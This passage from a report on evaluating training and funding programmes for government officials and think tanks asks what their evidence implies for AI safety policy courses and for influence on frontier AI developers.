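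The projects did better when they worked alongside officials on the officials' own problems than when they imposed a method. Training individuals was still the "bedrock", according to Itad's *Building Capacity to Use Research Evidence (BCURE)*, but their organisations needed tools and systems too. For example, a rule requiring officials to check a draft's references before sending it to Cabinet would have protected South Africa's AI policy even if every trained official had moved to another job.

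This evaluation covers far more of real government than the Pakistani trial does, but many of the interviewees ran the projects or took part in them, and interviews cannot show how often officials would have used evidence without BCURE. The evaluators can therefore explain why some projects worked better than others, but they cannot estimate an effect to compare with the ten points in Brazil. In DFID's *Management Response Building Capacity to Use Research Evidence*, the funder said it was pleased with "good results" across twelve countries, which is a more positive reading than the evaluators' emphasis on politics would suggest.

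### A decade of support for think tanks

The Think Tank Initiative supported institutions instead of individuals. IDRC, the Canadian agency that now helps fund the African Hub, managed it from 2008 to 2019 for six donors. NIRAS's *External evaluation of the think tank initiative (TTI) phase two, 2014-2019* (2019) puts the initiative's budget at well over 200 million Canadian dollars, for 43 think tanks in 20 countries in Africa, Asia and Latin America.

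Each think tank received between 500,000 and almost 2.5 million Canadian dollars. Even 43 grants at the maximum would total only about 108 million, so the range may cover just the second phase, or much of the budget may have gone to other things. Most of the direct support was core funding, which a think tank can spend on salaries, rent or its own research questions. BAISH's grant contracts, by contrast, do not let it pay salaries.

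The final evaluation, *External Evaluation of the Think Tank Initiative (TTI)* (Christoplos, Pain and colleagues, 2019), had to examine whether the grants strengthened think tanks and whether stronger think tanks led to changes in social and economic policy, as NIRAS's *External Evaluation of the Think Tank Initiative Phase 2* explains. An evaluator can check the first link fairly directly by looking at staff, finances and publications. The second is much harder to check, because a ministry that changes a policy has usually heard from many organisations.

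For the first phase, the evaluators collected 65 "Stories of Change" from people involved and checked them in interviews and workshops, according to CIPPEC's *Final Report of the External Evaluation of the Think Tank Initiative*. This is a modest form of process tracing, and AI safety programmes could easily copy it. But people asked for stories of change tend to report successes. A programme that collected every recommendation it had made in a year, including those that ministries ignored, would get a fairer picture of its influence.

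The donors chose which think tanks to fund, so they may have picked the ones most likely to grow anyway. Tracking the strongest rejected applicants would have given the donors a comparison, as it would for a fellowship. But with only 43 grantees across 20 countries, that comparison would have been almost as uncertain as the one with 40 trainees.

The initiative is most useful to AI safety as an example of long-term funding. Its donors supported institutions for about a decade, while many of the programmes in Latin America and Africa have money for a year or less. A group that must raise its next grant within months has good reason to count graduates, because it will have no other results to measure by then.

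### What carries over to AI safety

Brazilian mayors could easily adopt the reminder letters because the letters were cheap and uncontroversial, the decision was theirs to make, and several trials had measured the benefit. Advice on AI rarely has all these advantages. No trial has measured how many accidents a requirement to report AI incidents would prevent, and nobody can run a trial in which people lose control of a frontier model. Officials assessing such a risk have to rely on arguments, laboratory tests and expert opinion.

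Training in the use of evidence could make officials less receptive to AI safety advice. The Pakistani recruits who studied econometrics were willing to spend far more on randomised trials, but between a third and a half less on data that showed only a correlation. A graduate of that course might reasonably ask for evidence from a trial when someone warns of an AI catastrophe. But the course did not reduce what recruits would pay for the advice of senior officials, so officials who learn to value trials need not discount other sources.

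Some AI policies do resemble reminder letters. A ministry can require software suppliers to report serious failures, or test a chatbot in local languages before buying it. These measures cost little and don't require a foreign company to agree to anything beyond the sale. Organisers of a course for Asian officials could teach one such measure in detail and check 18 months later how many participants' offices had adopted it. A trial would work even better with local governments, because there are hundreds of them and a lottery could decide which get the training first.

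COMPASS, the proposed course for officials, could do something similar with the 60 places it plans for its first year. It could choose all 60 people at the start and draw lots for who joins the first group of 30. The others would serve as a comparison until their own course began, and nobody would lose a place. With groups this small, the organisers could reliably detect only a large effect, of about 0.7 standard deviations. They could probably tell whether people learned anything, but not whether their ministries changed a policy.

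The Brazilian result is also a rough guide to how much a course might achieve. About one in ten of the mayors who attended changed a policy because of the session. Junior officials need a superior's permission, which mayors do not, so a course for them would probably have a smaller effect even if the policy were equally simple. An estimate of one in ten would be very optimistic for a new AI law, which also needs the support of a minister and a parliament and takes several years.

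Influence over a foreign developer is even less direct. A mayor who believes reminder letters work can order them the next day, but a Kenyan official who believes a Californian company should delay a model has to persuade the company, or persuade other governments to put pressure on it. None of the studies from Pakistan, Brazil, BCURE or the Think Tank Initiative tested that kind of influence, so their results can't be used to estimate how often it succeeds.

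There are also too few frontier developers for a useful lottery, so investigators would have to rely on process tracing. They would need to know when an outside team reported a problem, what the company planned before then and what it changed afterwards. Developers hold most of these records and could help by using the reports they publish with new models to name the outside tests that led them to delay a release or add a safeguard.
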